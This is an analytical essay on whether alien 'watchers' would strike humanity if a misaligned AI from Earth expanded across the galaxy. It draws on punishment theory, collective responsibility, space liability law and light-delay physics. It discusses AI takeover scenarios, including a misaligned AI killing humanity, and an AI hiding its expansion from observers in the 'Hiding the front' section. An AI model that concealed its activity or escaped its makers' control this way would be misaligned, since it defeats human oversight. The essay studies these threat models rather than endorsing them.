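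On some human moral views, returns do not diminish. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so twice as many galaxies of happy people are twice as good. *No easy eutopia* calls such views linear and says that, on them, even an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, assuming the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to extremely good use. A total utilitarian would also prefer a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system, whereas Bostrom takes the opposite choice to be typical. Carlsmith remarks that the paperclip maximizer looks a lot like a total utilitarian.

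Putting an upper limit on value doesn't necessarily make humans less expansionist. Suppose that the value of the whole universe has a maximum, and that each additional good thing adds a little less than the one before. If the universe already contains vast numbers of civilizations, everything humanity could add is tiny by comparison, so the last galaxy humanity settled would add almost as much value as the first. In practice, someone with this view would want more galaxies about as steadily as a total utilitarian does. Having more neighbors would therefore make humans less modest, which weakens the hope that human modesty will reassure those neighbors. Avoiding this requires a low limit on the difference humanity itself makes, and *No easy eutopia* argues that views of this kind have serious problems of their own.

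Most people aren't utilitarians, and Bostrom is probably right about what they would choose for themselves. But even if each person is content with a little, a large population can still want a lot in total. *Superintelligence 25*, a reading-group post on an earlier book of Bostrom's, notes that if each person's needs level off, anyone who wants the largest total benefit should create more people.

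A modest majority may also have little reason to restrain an ambitious minority. *Convergence and Compromise* imagines a deal in which people with ordinary values get the Milky Way, total utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies, and both end up close to the best outcome they can imagine. *Stratified utopia*, an essay about a similar arrangement, gives an example in which one side values nearby resources 100 times as much as distant ones and the other side has the opposite preference. Each side gets 50.5 units of value if they split everything evenly, and 100 if each takes only what it values more. The essay gives its full arrangement only about a 5 percent chance, but for expansion it is enough that somebody wants the distant galaxies and nobody at home objects. The people who want them needn't be altruists. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions people who might collect galaxies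 for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has.

The contrast between satiable humans and insatiable machines is therefore weaker than it looks in Bostrom's appendix. How much alignment reduces the chance of offence depends on what humans would do with an obedient AI. Let m be the chance that a misaligned AI expands without limit, and a the chance that an aligned one does. Let e be the chance that unlimited expansion offends a watcher able to respond, and l the chance that a limited AI does. If watchers react only to expansion, then

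P(offence | misaligned) − P(offence | aligned) = (m − a)(e − l)

With made-up values of 0.8 for m, 0.9 for e and 0.1 for l, misalignment raises the chance of offence by 48 percentage points if humans would probably stay near home (a = 0.2). The increase is only 8 points if they would probably claim everything they could (a = 0.7).

The formula leaves out conduct at the border. Including it would probably widen the gap, because humans are more likely than a paperclip maximizer to leave inhabited systems alone. The formula also leaves out the possibility of a host made up of AIs that share one goal, in which case misalignment could make offence less likely. The first effect seems much more likely, so misalignment probably makes offence more likely overall. But if the comparison is with a human civilization that intends to take every galaxy it can reach, most of the difference depends on whether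 the humans would go around stars that others already occupy.

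## What a response would be for, and whom it would hit

If an AI from Earth provokes someone powerful enough to respond with force, whether that force hits humans depends largely on its purpose. A response meant to punish would target whoever was responsible. A response meant to stop the AI would target the places where it was operating, and may harm people who did nothing wrong, as firefighters may flood a neighbor's home while putting out a fire.

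According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated three questions about punishment: why have it at all, who may properly receive it, and how much they should receive. Answering one does not settle the others. Watchers could have an excellent reason to stop an AI but no reason to harm the people who built it. The third premise, that watchers would respond with force, would then be true, but the fifth, that the harm would fall on humanity, would be false.

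### Five aims

The same encyclopedia entry describes legal punishment as something that a body claiming authority imposes on a supposed offender, intending both to burden and to condemn them. Retribution, which makes offenders suffer because they deserve it, fits this description best. It comes after the offence and can wait as long as the offender exists. Retribution against Earth would treat humans as culprits. It is also hard to attribute to aliens with confidence, because although many people feel that wrongdoers should suffer, a watcher that cared only about results would see no point in suffering that changed nobody's behavior.

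Watchers might instead want to deter others, and then the target depends on the audience. They would have to hurt an AI to frighten other AIs, or hurt the builders to frighten other civilizations that were thinking of building one. Deterring other builders is the only aim for which harming humans could be the entire purpose even if humans had lost control of their AI. The strike would come after the offence, and outsiders would have to be able to see it and work out what it was for. The threat of later retaliation is unlikely to stop builders who already accept the risk that a misaligned AI may kill them, but it might stop those who are sure they can control their AI and plan to take the galaxy with it.

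Watchers who wanted to prevent the AI's further growth would destroy whatever makes its next probes, as early as they could. At first, all of the computers, power stations and rockets it needs are on Earth, among eight billion people who would die as bystanders. If the AI later has equally productive factories at 1,000 stars, destroying the ones around the Sun would remove only 0.1% of its capacity.

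Containment means stopping the AI's expansion at a boundary and leaving everything inside it alone. It would target the expansion front and last as long as the AI kept trying to expand. Nobody on Earth would be hurt, but humans would be confined along with the AI, and anyone who had hoped to settle distant galaxies would lose the chance.

Finally, watchers who had lost a star system might want another in return. They would take it from whoever held the most, which by then would probably be the AI. This would be compensation for a loss, so it wouldn't require anyone to be guilty. It would hurt humans only if they owned or lived on something worth taking.

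These aims also differ in how likely they are to lead to the use of force. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how to keep order among space colonies, asks whose job it would be to punish an aggressor that had conquered an occupied galaxy. Punishment might be difficult and take a lot of resources, and all the neighbors would prefer to stay out of it and strengthen their own defences. Forethought concludes that order in space has to rest on preventing violations, and proposes sending a supervising AI with every probe. The neighbors' reluctance is a serious problem for retribution and deterrence, where one power does the work and others share the benefit, but less of a problem for a power defending itself. So if watchers use force at all, they will most likely do it to prevent growth or contain it, and neither aim requires them to want to hurt humans.

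### What would be left to punish

By the time anyone responds, the AI may have killed humanity. Humans may instead be alive but powerless, perhaps because the AI keeps them as a curiosity or hasn't needed their land. Or humans may have ordered the expansion themselves. The table shows what each aim would mean for people on Earth in these three cases.

| Aim | The AI has killed humanity | Humans survive without power | Humans direct the expansion |
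|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Only the AI is left to blame | Falls on humans only if watchers blame the makers | Humans are culprits |
| Deterring others | Can frighten other AIs, but no makers remain to punish | Humans might serve as the example | Humans are the obvious example |
| Preventing growth | No living person to hurt | Humans are bystanders if they live near the machines | Humans are targets, because they give the orders |
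| Containment | No living person to confine | Humans are unhurt but shut in with the AI | Humans are unhurt but confined |
| Compensation | Comes from what the AI holds | Comes from what the AI holds, which may include humans' home | Comes from human property |

If humanity is dead, the fifth premise fails in any sense that matters to a living person, though a strike might still destroy libraries or the remaining animals and plants, which some people care about. Counting the AI as humanity's successor does not rescue the premise. Bostrom distinguishes a superintelligent civilization that humanity develops into from independent AIs that merely "emanate" from it. The first kind would include uploaded human minds and descendants who had changed a great deal, and people today might well care what happened to them. A paperclip maximizer that had killed everyone would be the second kind. Watchers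 might call it Earth's heir and punish it as such, but this would give nobody on Earth a prudential reason to fear the punishment, so defining "successor" widely enough to include it would make the premise useless for the argument.

An early strike could arrive while people were still alive. Even if the AI was about to kill them, the strike would take away whatever time they had left and any chance of regaining control.

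Powerless survivors are in a worse position than the table suggests. They can't surrender on the AI's behalf or switch it off, and they probably can't leave. Their safety depends on where the AI keeps its machinery. People on a reserve far from any factory might live through a war without noticing it, but an attack on the AI's main computers would kill anyone living above them. Watchers who cared about such people might try to free them, so a response could even help the survivors.

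If humans directed the expansion, the case for punishing them is nearly complete, because they made the decision, can reverse it, and own what they took. But in this case the AI is aligned, or at least obedient. Blame increases with control, and misalignment is largely a loss of control. Watchers who punish the guilty therefore probably have more reason to harm humans who own an obedient AI than humans whose AI escaped their control, which is the opposite of what the whole argument needs. To show that misalignment adds to the danger, one has to rely on harm to bystanders, or on watchers who blame makers for losing control.

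Time weakens the case for blame even where humans gave the order. A response might take thousands of years to arrive, and the people it reached would not have been alive when the probes left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) reports that the philosopher Janna Thompson thinks this is normally a very good reason to deny that people are responsible. She makes an exception for states, corporations and organized religions, because their decision-making bodies outlast their members. A human government that had run the expansion for 10,000 years might therefore be responsible for starting it. Powerless survivors would have no such body. They might have grown rich on energy the AI stole, and some philosophers think that benefiting from a past injustice can make a group responsible for it. Thompson replies that benefiting from a harm is not the same as causing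 it, though it might make people responsible for prolonging the harm. People who had no way to refuse the benefit would not be responsible even for that.

### Do makers answer for a machine they cannot control?

In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for the problem of machines whose makers can neither predict nor control their behavior. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), it is then difficult to hold the manufacturer responsible, and society has to ban the machine or accept that nobody will answer for what it does. Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls those who think nothing can close the gap "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can cope with it "deflationists". One position in between is Goetze's proposal that makers bear vicarious responsibility because they are morally entangled with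 what they made.

A simpler way to close the gap is to say that humans are responsible because the AI is the means they chose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) mentions this as a possible basis for regulation. It is convincing for a company that uses an AI to approve loans, but less so for a superintelligence that kills the company's directors, because by then the AI is no longer anyone's means of doing anything. An AI can also outlast the people responsible for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while the AI keeps running, and that a once harmless system may become harmful because it or the world has changed.

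The gap exists partly because human law treats AI as a thing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares it to a dog, which can injure people but cannot be liable for the injury. Watchers may not see a superintelligence this way, especially if they are AIs themselves. A superintelligence can understand a rule, predict what will happen if it breaks the rule, and break it anyway. If that is enough to make it an offender, there is no gap, and watchers would be less tempted to blame a human.

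However, makers who lacked control when the harm happened may have had it earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we blame them for getting into the car. Likewise, someone is reckless if they build an AI without a very good reason, knowing that it might escape and consume inhabited worlds. Knowing that they can't predict exactly what it will do makes building it more reckless. Bostrom hints in his draft that watchers might care about such things, writing that the cosmic host may scrutinize how humans arrived at a choice as well as the choice itself. He also compares makers to parents, who have reason to raise good citizens, though people rarely punish parents for what their grown children do.

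I think recklessness is the best argument for blaming the AI's makers, but it applies to very few people. It covers those who built it, those who paid for it, and officials who could have stopped them and knew why they should. A strike on Earth would kill everyone else as well.

### Could humanity be guilty as a whole?

To justify such a strike as punishment, watchers would have to hold humanity responsible as a group. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, argues that any moral responsibility assigned to a group must be divided among its members, with none left over for the group itself. On this view, "humanity is to blame" means that some engineers and executives bear large shares of the blame, some voters bear tiny ones, and newborns bear none.

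Other philosophers accept that groups can be guilty in their own right, but they mostly mean organized ones. The encyclopedia entry on collective responsibility describes Peter French's distinction between a mere collection of people and an organization, such as a corporation, that has its own procedures for making decisions. Humanity has no such procedures. Jan Narveson thinks that responsibility shrinks or disappears when a group's members can choose neither to join nor to leave, as is the case with the human species.

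Virginia Held's work offers a stronger case for blaming humanity as a whole. She argues that strangers who watch an attack can be to blame as a group if they could have organized themselves to stop it and did not. Humanity's failure to agree on limits for dangerous AI looks similar. But Held's bystanders are all present and can see what is happening, while most people have little idea what AI companies are doing and no realistic way to stop them. Joel Feinberg extends blame less widely, to groups in which everyone shares a fault but only one member's fault happens to cause harm. If five companies take the same gamble and one company's AI escapes, the other four were just as reckless but luckier. This would spread the blame across the industry, but not to all eight billion people.

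All of this is human philosophy, and watchers may never have felt a need for it. Humans often blame whole nations even though they don't share thoughts, and a species whose members did share them might find it natural to treat a planet as one person.

### Could outsiders tell the makers from the machine?

Suppose the watchers do want to spare the innocent. From far away, an obedient AI and a rebellious one could look identical, since both turn planets into machines. The expansion itself would be some evidence, however. Suppose, using made-up numbers from the previous section, that 80 percent of misaligned AIs expand without limit and 20 percent of aligned ones do, and that the two kinds are equally common. The share of unlimited expansions that the makers intended is then

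0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20 percent

so the watchers should guess that the makers had lost control. If 70 percent of aligned AIs expand without limit, the share rises to 47 percent, and the watchers can conclude very little.

Closer inspection would give only limited evidence of whether the AI was doing what its makers wanted. Silence from Earth might mean that everyone was dead, or that people no longer used radio. A misaligned AI could send messages in its makers' name. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, a forum post that proposes a pact against misaligned AIs, relies on one superintelligence reading another's source code. Even if the code revealed the AI's goals, the inspectors would still have to know what its makers had wanted, which might be difficult if the makers had been dead for a million years.

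Watchers might also judge humans as humans would judge them. Baum and colleagues group aliens losing control of an AI with invasive species and physics accidents, and note that the aliens would probably harm themselves too. By the same standard, humans who lost control of an AI would be incompetent rather than hostile. That makes retribution less appropriate, but it might make prevention look more urgent, because incompetent people may repeat the mistake.

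### An analogy from space law

Human law already has rules for damage that one party's space objects do to another party's property. They are only an analogy here, since they bind only states on Earth. The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971, in force since September 1972) makes a "launching State" pay for damage. The term covers a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or has its territory or facility used for the launch. By analogy, Earth would be answerable for probes that left from its surface even if no human had ordered the launch.

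Whether a victim must prove fault depends on where the damage happens. A state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, meaning that it pays even if it was not at fault. If the object hits another state's spacecraft in space, the launching state pays only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. A natural extension would be for humanity to owe compensation for any damage to an inhabited alien planet, but for damage to an alien probe in space only if humans were at fault.

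When several states launch an object together, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards. This comes close to treating humanity as a single debtor, so the victim doesn't need to know which laboratory made the mistake.

But the victim can claim only compensation, enough to restore the condition that would have existed without the damage. The convention gives nobody a right to bomb the launching state. According to Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Liability Convention*, states have invoked the convention once, after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Liability without fault is tolerable partly because the remedy is limited to compensation. Someone who used the treaty to justify destroying Earth would be applying its low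 standard of proof without that limit.

The convention also lets a launching state escape absolute liability to the extent that the claimant's own gross negligence caused the damage, as long as the launching state's activities were lawful. By the same reasoning, watchers who had seen the AI coming and could easily have warned humanity might have a weaker claim. The convention does not cover harm to the launching state's own nationals, so people ruined by their own AI would have no claim under it, even though they would be the AI's first victims.

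The analogy fails once the probes copy themselves. A probe that another probe builds at a distant star has never been on Earth, and the treaty's drafters had no reason to say who should pay for damage done by its later copies. There would also be no court to hear a claim. Under the convention, each side appoints one member of a three-person claims commission, and the two sides choose the chair together. This assumes that they can communicate and that neither plans to exterminate the other.

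### A rule nobody has heard

If watchers have a rule against reckless expansion, they have not told humanity. This causes one problem for deterrence and another for fairness.

The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that deterrence is about influencing an enemy's intentions, and that the hardest part is communicating one's own. In *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's satire about nuclear war, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy the world after an attack, but has kept it secret. War on the Rocks, a website about military strategy, points out that such a machine guarantees retaliation but cannot deter the attack it is meant to prevent. Similarly, watchers cannot deter anyone with a rule they keep secret.

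Punishing people under a secret rule also looks unfair, and most legal systems forbid it in principle. Bostrom argues that newcomers can have moral reason to obey rules they had no part in making, as when an immigrant obeys laws that seem mildly harmful. But an immigrant can look up the law, and Bostrom accepts that humans often don't know what cosmic norms require. He also considers the possibility that the host cares much more about what a later, better-informed humanity does.

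Watchers could answer that the punishment is meant to teach other civilizations that see it, since humanity could not learn from its own destruction. But a universalist should find it hard to accept killing one people to send a message to another. The message would also have to be clear, and a distant astronomer who saw an inhabited planet burn might be unable to tell whether it was punishment for building an AI, an accident with one, or a war over something else. Vinding's silent rulers could not explain the strike without giving up their silence.

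They could also answer that humans should have worked the rule out. The strength of that answer depends on the rule. Humans can know without being told that it is wrong to kill a planet's inhabitants and take it, and Sagan and Newman wrote in 1983 that other species would want to destroy runaway probes. A rule against using empty stars, or against building a superintelligence at all, is much harder to guess. Bostrom thinks the host may want humanity to build one. He also expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at discovering cosmic norms, in which case ignorance would be a better excuse for the makers than for the AI.

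The best reply is that prevention doesn't require notice. A health officer may isolate a traveler who has never heard of the disease they are carrying. This is true, but watchers who rely on it can no longer claim to be punishing anyone. Some theorists deny that incapacitation, making someone unable to offend, is a punitive aim. A person isolated for other people's safety also has a strong claim to the gentlest treatment that works. So if a warning would have been enough, watchers who struck without giving one have wronged the people they killed, however good their reason for wanting the AI stopped.

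Whoever wrote *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* took the problem of notice seriously. The post proposes that humanity broadcast what it knows about alignment together with a promise. If humans ever build an aligned superintelligence, it will treat as an enemy any AI it meets that is not aligned with its makers' values. It will also oppose an aligned AI whose makers heard the promise and did not make the same one, on the grounds that they enjoyed the protection and gave nothing in return. It will share the universe with those who joined. So this rule targets AIs that betray their makers, and it threatens makers only if they knew about it. Watchers with such a rule would be avenging humanity if its AI went wrong. The post admits to having no good way of sending the message, since Earth's radio signals should stay legible for only a few hundred light-years.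 (James_Miller and avturchin's plan to warn other civilizations might also lessen the blame.)

### Norms and domination

A rule is a norm if several parties expect one another to keep it, and sustain it by enforcing it on each other or by restraining themselves in return. It is domination if it holds only because one party can impose it on everyone else with little effort or loss. The entry on legal punishment draws a similar contrast when it argues that criminal law claims to be more than "a gunman writ large". Punishment in the full sense condemns someone for breaking a rule that the punisher claims authority to enforce. A gunman can hurt people for disobeying, but he has no real authority over them, even if he claims it.

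Norms among civilizations could develop through contact, influence or modelling. Contact provides the best basis for punishment, because neighbors who trade or fight know the rules and can see when someone breaks them. But they can see only what happens near their borders. They could know that an AI had entered their territory without knowing who had programmed it or how carefully. Contact therefore supports punishing an AI for what it does at the border much better than punishing its makers for what they did at home. Humanity would also be unfamiliar with any norm that developed before it arrived.

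Civilizations might also influence regions they don't govern. Long delays make repeated bargaining difficult, so a strong power would probably announce in advance what it would reward and what it would attack. If other powers had similar policies and each expected the rest to follow them, those shared expectations could support penalties. If there were only one such power, the arrangement would be domination. In either case, the policy has to reach those it is meant to influence, and no such policy has reached Earth.

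Modelling means that civilizations predict one another's choices without ever communicating. It works best among minds that reason alike, and humans know far too little about any alien mind to take part with confidence. Modelling also doesn't let a civilization attack Earth if it can't physically reach it.

None of these routes gives much support to a punitive attack on humanity for losing control of an AI. Domination could lead to one, because a dominant power needs nobody's agreement and may not care who is guilty. Humans would have a prudential reason to obey such a power, as they would a gunman, but the moral reasons Bostrom gives for respecting shared norms would be weaker. The power would choose targets that were useful and easy to destroy. While the AI's machines were all on Earth, it would have a reason to strike there whether or not it blamed humans.

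## Distance, delay and the AI's head start

Distance largely determines whether anyone watching could strike Earth before any of the AI's machines leave. Nobody can react to an event before its light reaches them, and nothing they send in reply can travel faster than light.

### A hundred light-years away

Suppose an AI starts spreading from Earth in year 0 and its expansion front moves outward at speed v. Watchers at distance D see this when the first light from it arrives, at D/c, where c is the speed of light. They respond immediately, with something that travels at speed u. If they aim at Earth, it has to cross the whole distance, so it arrives at

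D/c + D/u

If they aim at the front, the trip is shorter. By the time they get the news, the front has already covered vD/c, which leaves a gap of D(1 − v/c). The front and the force then close this gap from both sides, at a combined speed of u + v, and meet at

D/c + D(1 − v/c)/(u + v)

In this example, an AI spreads from Earth at half the speed of light, and watchers 100 light-years away can send a response at 90 percent of light speed. They see the expansion begin in year 100, when the AI's front is already halfway to them. A force that leaves at once meets the front in about year 136, 68 light-years from Earth and 32 from the watchers' home. A projectile launched at Earth at the same time arrives in about year 211.

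By then, if nothing has stopped the AI, its territory has a radius of about 106 light-years. Near the Sun there is roughly one star per 10 cubic parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light-years), so the AI has reached about 14,000 stars. Even if it needs 50 years to build up its industry at each one, it has finished at more than 6,000. The strike would kill anyone still living on Earth but hardly affect the AI.

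The strike would also come too late to protect the watchers. The AI's front would reach their star in year 200, and the projectile would hit Earth 11 years later. The same is true at any distance D if the AI expands faster than half the speed of light, because its front then reaches the watchers before 2D/c, the earliest that even a laser beam fired in response could hit Earth.

An AI that expanded more slowly would leave Earth worth attacking for longer. The table assumes that the watchers are 100 light-years away and that their response travels at 90 percent of light speed, and varies only the speed of the AI's expansion front. The projectile hits Earth in year 211 in every case.

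| Speed of the front | Front reaches the watchers if unopposed | Force meets the front | AI's radius when the projectile hits Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | Year 10,000 | Year 209 | 2 light-years (no star but the Sun) |
| 10% | Year 1,000 | Year 190 | 21 light-years (about 110 stars) |
| 50% | Year 200 | Year 136 | 106 light-years (about 14,000 stars) |
| 90% | Year 111 | Year 106 | 190 light-years (about 80,000 stars) |

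At 1 percent of light speed, which Lane thought fast enough for alien probes to cross the galaxy, the AI would not yet have reached the nearest other star when the projectile arrived. Destroying its bases around the Sun might then nearly end the expansion, though any probes already in flight would continue. At half the speed of light, only watchers within about 4 light-years could hit Earth before the AI reached another star, and the nearest other star is slightly farther than that.

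If the AI expands at half the speed of light, watchers 100 light-years away have 100 years between the first light's arrival and the front's. At 90 percent of light speed, they have 11 years. These figures are best cases for the watchers, because they assume that someone notices the light, understands it and launches a response on the same day.

They may also be farther away. In *MAD with aliens?*, an analysis of deterrence between civilizations, Korhonen (2013) calculated that a million civilizations spread evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light-years apart, and 100,000 would be about 430 apart. When an attack arrived, the attacker's information about its target would be at least 400 years out of date in the first case and almost 900 in the second. Korhonen was thinking of a target like humanity, which might develop weapons in the meantime. An AI spreading at half the speed of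 light would have taken roughly a million stars by the time a projectile from 430 light-years away hit Earth.

### Watchers already in the solar system

For watchers stationed in the solar system, the delay almost disappears. Light from Earth would reach a hidden machine 100 times as far from the Sun as Earth is in 14 hours, and a weapon travelling at only 1 percent of light speed could get from there to Earth in 58 days. A probe launched by the AI at half the speed of light would by then have covered less than 2 percent of the distance to the nearest star.

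But destroying Earth would not bring that probe back, and catching it could be difficult. If an interceptor with speed u leaves the same place τ years after a probe with speed v, it catches up uτ/(u − v) years after the probe's launch. With a one-year delay, an interceptor at 90 percent of light speed would catch a probe at 50 percent after two and a quarter years, a little over a light-year out. If the probe is as fast as the interceptor, the interceptor never catches it. Resident watchers, who are the most able to stop the AI, therefore have a strong reason to act before the first launch. Acting then would also be the most dangerous for humans, because the AI would still share a planet with eight billion people.

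Korhonen doubts that such watchers would be hostile. A civilization a billion years old would have had time to station automated sentinels in most star systems, and Korhonen thinks a hostile one would be making a serious mistake by waiting for its victims to develop technology. Lane answered that the watchers can safely wait as long as they can still act quickly. This is reasonable if they can see what is happening, but 58 days might be too slow against a superintelligence that prepared its launches in secret.

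Humans can't rule out watchers already nearby just because they haven't found any. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a game-theoretic study of whether to strike a newly discovered neighbor, assumes that nobody can be certain of having found every capable agent nearby. Responses take longer from farther away, but an undiscovered agent could be close enough for the first response to come almost immediately.

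Dam also distinguishes replies to the AI from attacks that would have come anyway, which can land at any time. Watchers 100 light-years away might have fired at Earth 111 years ago because of what they saw in its atmosphere, and the projectile could arrive the day after someone switches on a superintelligence. The damage from that attack would not be a consequence of building the AI.

### What a projectile would do

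Anything that moves at a large fraction of light speed is a powerful weapon, even without explosives. Its kinetic energy is

E = mc²(1/√(1 − u²/c²) − 1)

Korhonen gives the kinetic energy of a 1,000-kilogram mass at half the speed of light as 3.33 gigatons of TNT. The largest bomb ever exploded released about 0.05 or 0.06 gigatons, and Korhonen cites an estimate of 6.5 gigatons for all the world's nuclear weapons together. Two tons at half the speed of light would carry slightly more energy than that whole arsenal. At 90 percent of light speed, the formula gives about 28 gigatons for a single ton.

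The Sun emits that much energy in less than a millionth of a second. A civilization that used even a small part of a star's output could easily spare the energy to attack Earth, even though Earth has no military value.

A ton of matter moving at half the speed of light would not blow Earth apart. That would take about 10^32 joules, roughly 7 trillion times the projectile's kinetic energy. Killing the people on Earth would take far less, and an attacker could send thousands of projectiles.

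Humans would get very little warning. Korhonen estimated that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble could detect the heat of a probe like Daedalus, an early design for a fusion-powered starship, at 10 to 20 times the Sun's distance from Earth. At 12 percent of light speed, the probe would hit 12 to 24 hours later with the energy of about 145 gigatons of TNT.

Faster weapons would give less warning but could hardly steer. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel so close to light speed that its clocks run 10,000 times slower than clocks at rest. Light it emits from a light-year away arrives only 0.15 seconds before the vessel. With engines that push as hard as Earth's gravity, it could shift its path sideways by less than 50,000 kilometers over that last light-year. This is enough to dodge a defender's shots, but not to follow a target that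 moves farther than that from its expected path. Earth would be easy to hit because anyone can calculate its orbit far in advance.

An AI spread across thousands of stars would be a very different target. To finish it off, an attacker has to destroy every machine that can rebuild the rest. Suppose the AI has one such factory at each of 14,000 stars, and each attack succeeds with a probability of 99.9 percent, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

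0.999^14,000 ≈ 0.0000008

or less than one in a million, and on average 14 factories survive. Real failures might not be independent, since a flaw that all the factories shared could let one kind of weapon destroy them all. But the AI could also have many factories at each star, and could hide some of them.

Korhonen makes the same point about biological survivors, who might live in habitats at the edge of their solar system or on ships that left before the attack. He calculates that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year could become seven billion in a little over 700 years, though at that rate it would take about 1,400. Machines that build copies of themselves could presumably recover much faster.

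### Seeds and armies

Watchers could destroy things with projectiles, but they would need an army to take territory back from the AI, and Hanson thinks armies travel much more slowly than settlers. His 2022 post "An Alien War Nightmare", reprinted in *Our Future*, explains that a civilization can expand at half the speed of light because it only has to accelerate tiny seeds, which grow using what they find on arrival. An army has to arrive at full strength, so Hanson suspects that moving large forces faster than about 2 percent of light speed would take a ruinous amount of energy, unless they could recover the energy of their motion when they stop.

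If the army in the earlier example travels at only u = 0.02c and leaves in year 100, it meets the front in year 196, less than 2 light-years from home. Even if it could continue to Earth without resistance, it would not arrive until about year 5,100. Watchers could therefore bombard Earth within about a century of learning about the AI, but they would have to fight the AI itself very close to home.

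Hanson expects the side with more resources near the fighting to win most battles. A beam fired from far away works only against a target whose future position the attacker can predict, so sensible civilizations would keep their important equipment moving and away from stars that an enemy might be able to blow up.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. Millidge, who warns that the essay is not by a physicist, imagines a war between two equally advanced civilizations that each control one of two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. In a 2026 talk about the essay for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin discusses the three weapons the civilizations could use.

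Lasers give no warning. If a civilization could fire from stars all over its galaxy at once, it might deliver 10^35 watts to a planet-sized target, enough to blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But from 2.5 million light-years away, the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes just as long to arrive. The attacker can therefore hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but not habitats that move at random.

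Projectiles can correct their course on the way, but defenders who see the launch of one travelling at 90 percent of light speed have almost 280,000 years to prepare. A small push early enough would make it miss, so they don't have to destroy it.

Invasion fleets do worst because they have to slow down. According to the extract from Millidge's essay in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), they must carry fuel for braking, burn more fuel to accelerate it, and point their exhaust at the enemy, possibly for thousands of years. Magnetic sails can brake without exhaust, but the drag produces heat that defenders can see.

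If defenders do have this advantage, watchers could probably hold their own stars against the AI, and the AI could probably hold whatever it had already taken. Containing the AI therefore looks much more achievable than destroying it. Earth would not benefit, because the advantage depends on having spread out and prepared, and Wiblin points out that humanity has done neither. The AI might intercept a projectile crossing AI-held space, which would take about 75 years in the example, but only if the AI had some reason to protect the solar system.

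The comparison with evenly matched galaxies may overstate the AI's security, however. Millidge makes an exception for a civilization that has only just taken over its galaxy, because a first strike might destroy such a civilization with few resources. A 100-year-old AI might be just as vulnerable to neighbors who have had a million years to prepare. This depends on how quickly a superintelligence reaches the limits of technology. If it takes only decades, the neighbors' age gives them little advantage beyond the resources they have already gathered.

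Those resources could be decisive if they were in the right places. A reader commenting on *Hidden universal expansion*, a forum post about how civilizations might spread, suggests that a few thousand tons of telescopes and factories could be enough to hold a star system. The factories would already be running when a hostile probe arrived, so they could outgrow it. Watchers who had equipped every star around them this way could stop the AI's front without moving an army. Otherwise, they could still send seeds of their own, which at 90 percent of light speed would reach stars within about 32 light-years of home before the AI did.

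Hanson's nightmare is that a civilization could overwhelm its neighbor's border defences. It could tax its interior heavily, spend centuries moving the proceeds to the border, and build a force so large that the neighbor fled or surrendered. Two civilizations might also gang up on a third. This could happen only if defence had no more than a small advantage, and the winner would still advance at only about 2 percent of light speed. If watchers pushed the AI back at that speed from a border 100 light-years out, they would take about 5,000 years to reach Earth.

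### Hiding the front

The timing so far assumes that the AI doesn't try to hide. In *Hidden universal expansion*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an expanding civilization might conceal itself, at least for a while. Light from the expansion travels ahead of it and gives everyone in its path some warning. Even if they were too weak to fight, they could flee at close to light speed and develop weapons over the following ages. To prevent this, the expander might delay its most visible projects, such as building energy collectors around stars, until it had surrounded everyone who might flee.

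Armstrong was explaining why humans might see no aliens, but the same reasoning applies to an AI leaving Earth. If it hides all signs of its activity for h years, the watchers' warning shrinks to

D(1/v − 1/c) − h

If watchers were 100 light-years away and the AI moved at 90 percent of light speed, 11 years of hiding would leave them with no warning.

One objection in the discussion below the post is that the expander would gain very little from hiding, because its neighbors could only respond to a warning by claiming territory as fast as possible, which they should already be doing if they want territory. But a warning might prompt watchers who are happy at home to build weapons. Hiding may also be hard. One participant doubts that anyone can send probes through dusty interstellar space at close to light speed without using many resources or giving themselves away.

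Speed does much of the same work as hiding. Another comment asks how often an expander whose light has reached some place has not yet arrived there itself. At any given time, its light fills a sphere of radius ct and its machines fill one of radius vt, so the fraction of the larger sphere that lies outside the smaller one is

1 − (v/c)³

(The comment misprints this as (v/c)³, though its percentages come from roughly the right formula.) If watchers are scattered evenly through space, then among those who could have seen the AI, this is also the fraction it has not yet overrun. That fraction is 87.5 percent if the AI spreads at half the speed of light, 27 percent at 90 percent of light speed, and 3 percent at 99 percent. A very fast AI would give few watchers the chance to respond.

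### Powers in other galaxies

If the nearest watchers are far outside the Milky Way, the delays are so long that the target would change before a strike arrived. The best-known estimate of these distances comes from Hanson's model of grabby civilizations. In the version *Our Future* reprints, such civilizations start about once per million galaxies, expand at around half the speed of light and already fill roughly half the universe. If humanity's descendants became a grabby civilization, they would meet another in about a billion years. The paper by Hanson and colleagues gives a range of 200 million to 2 billion years.

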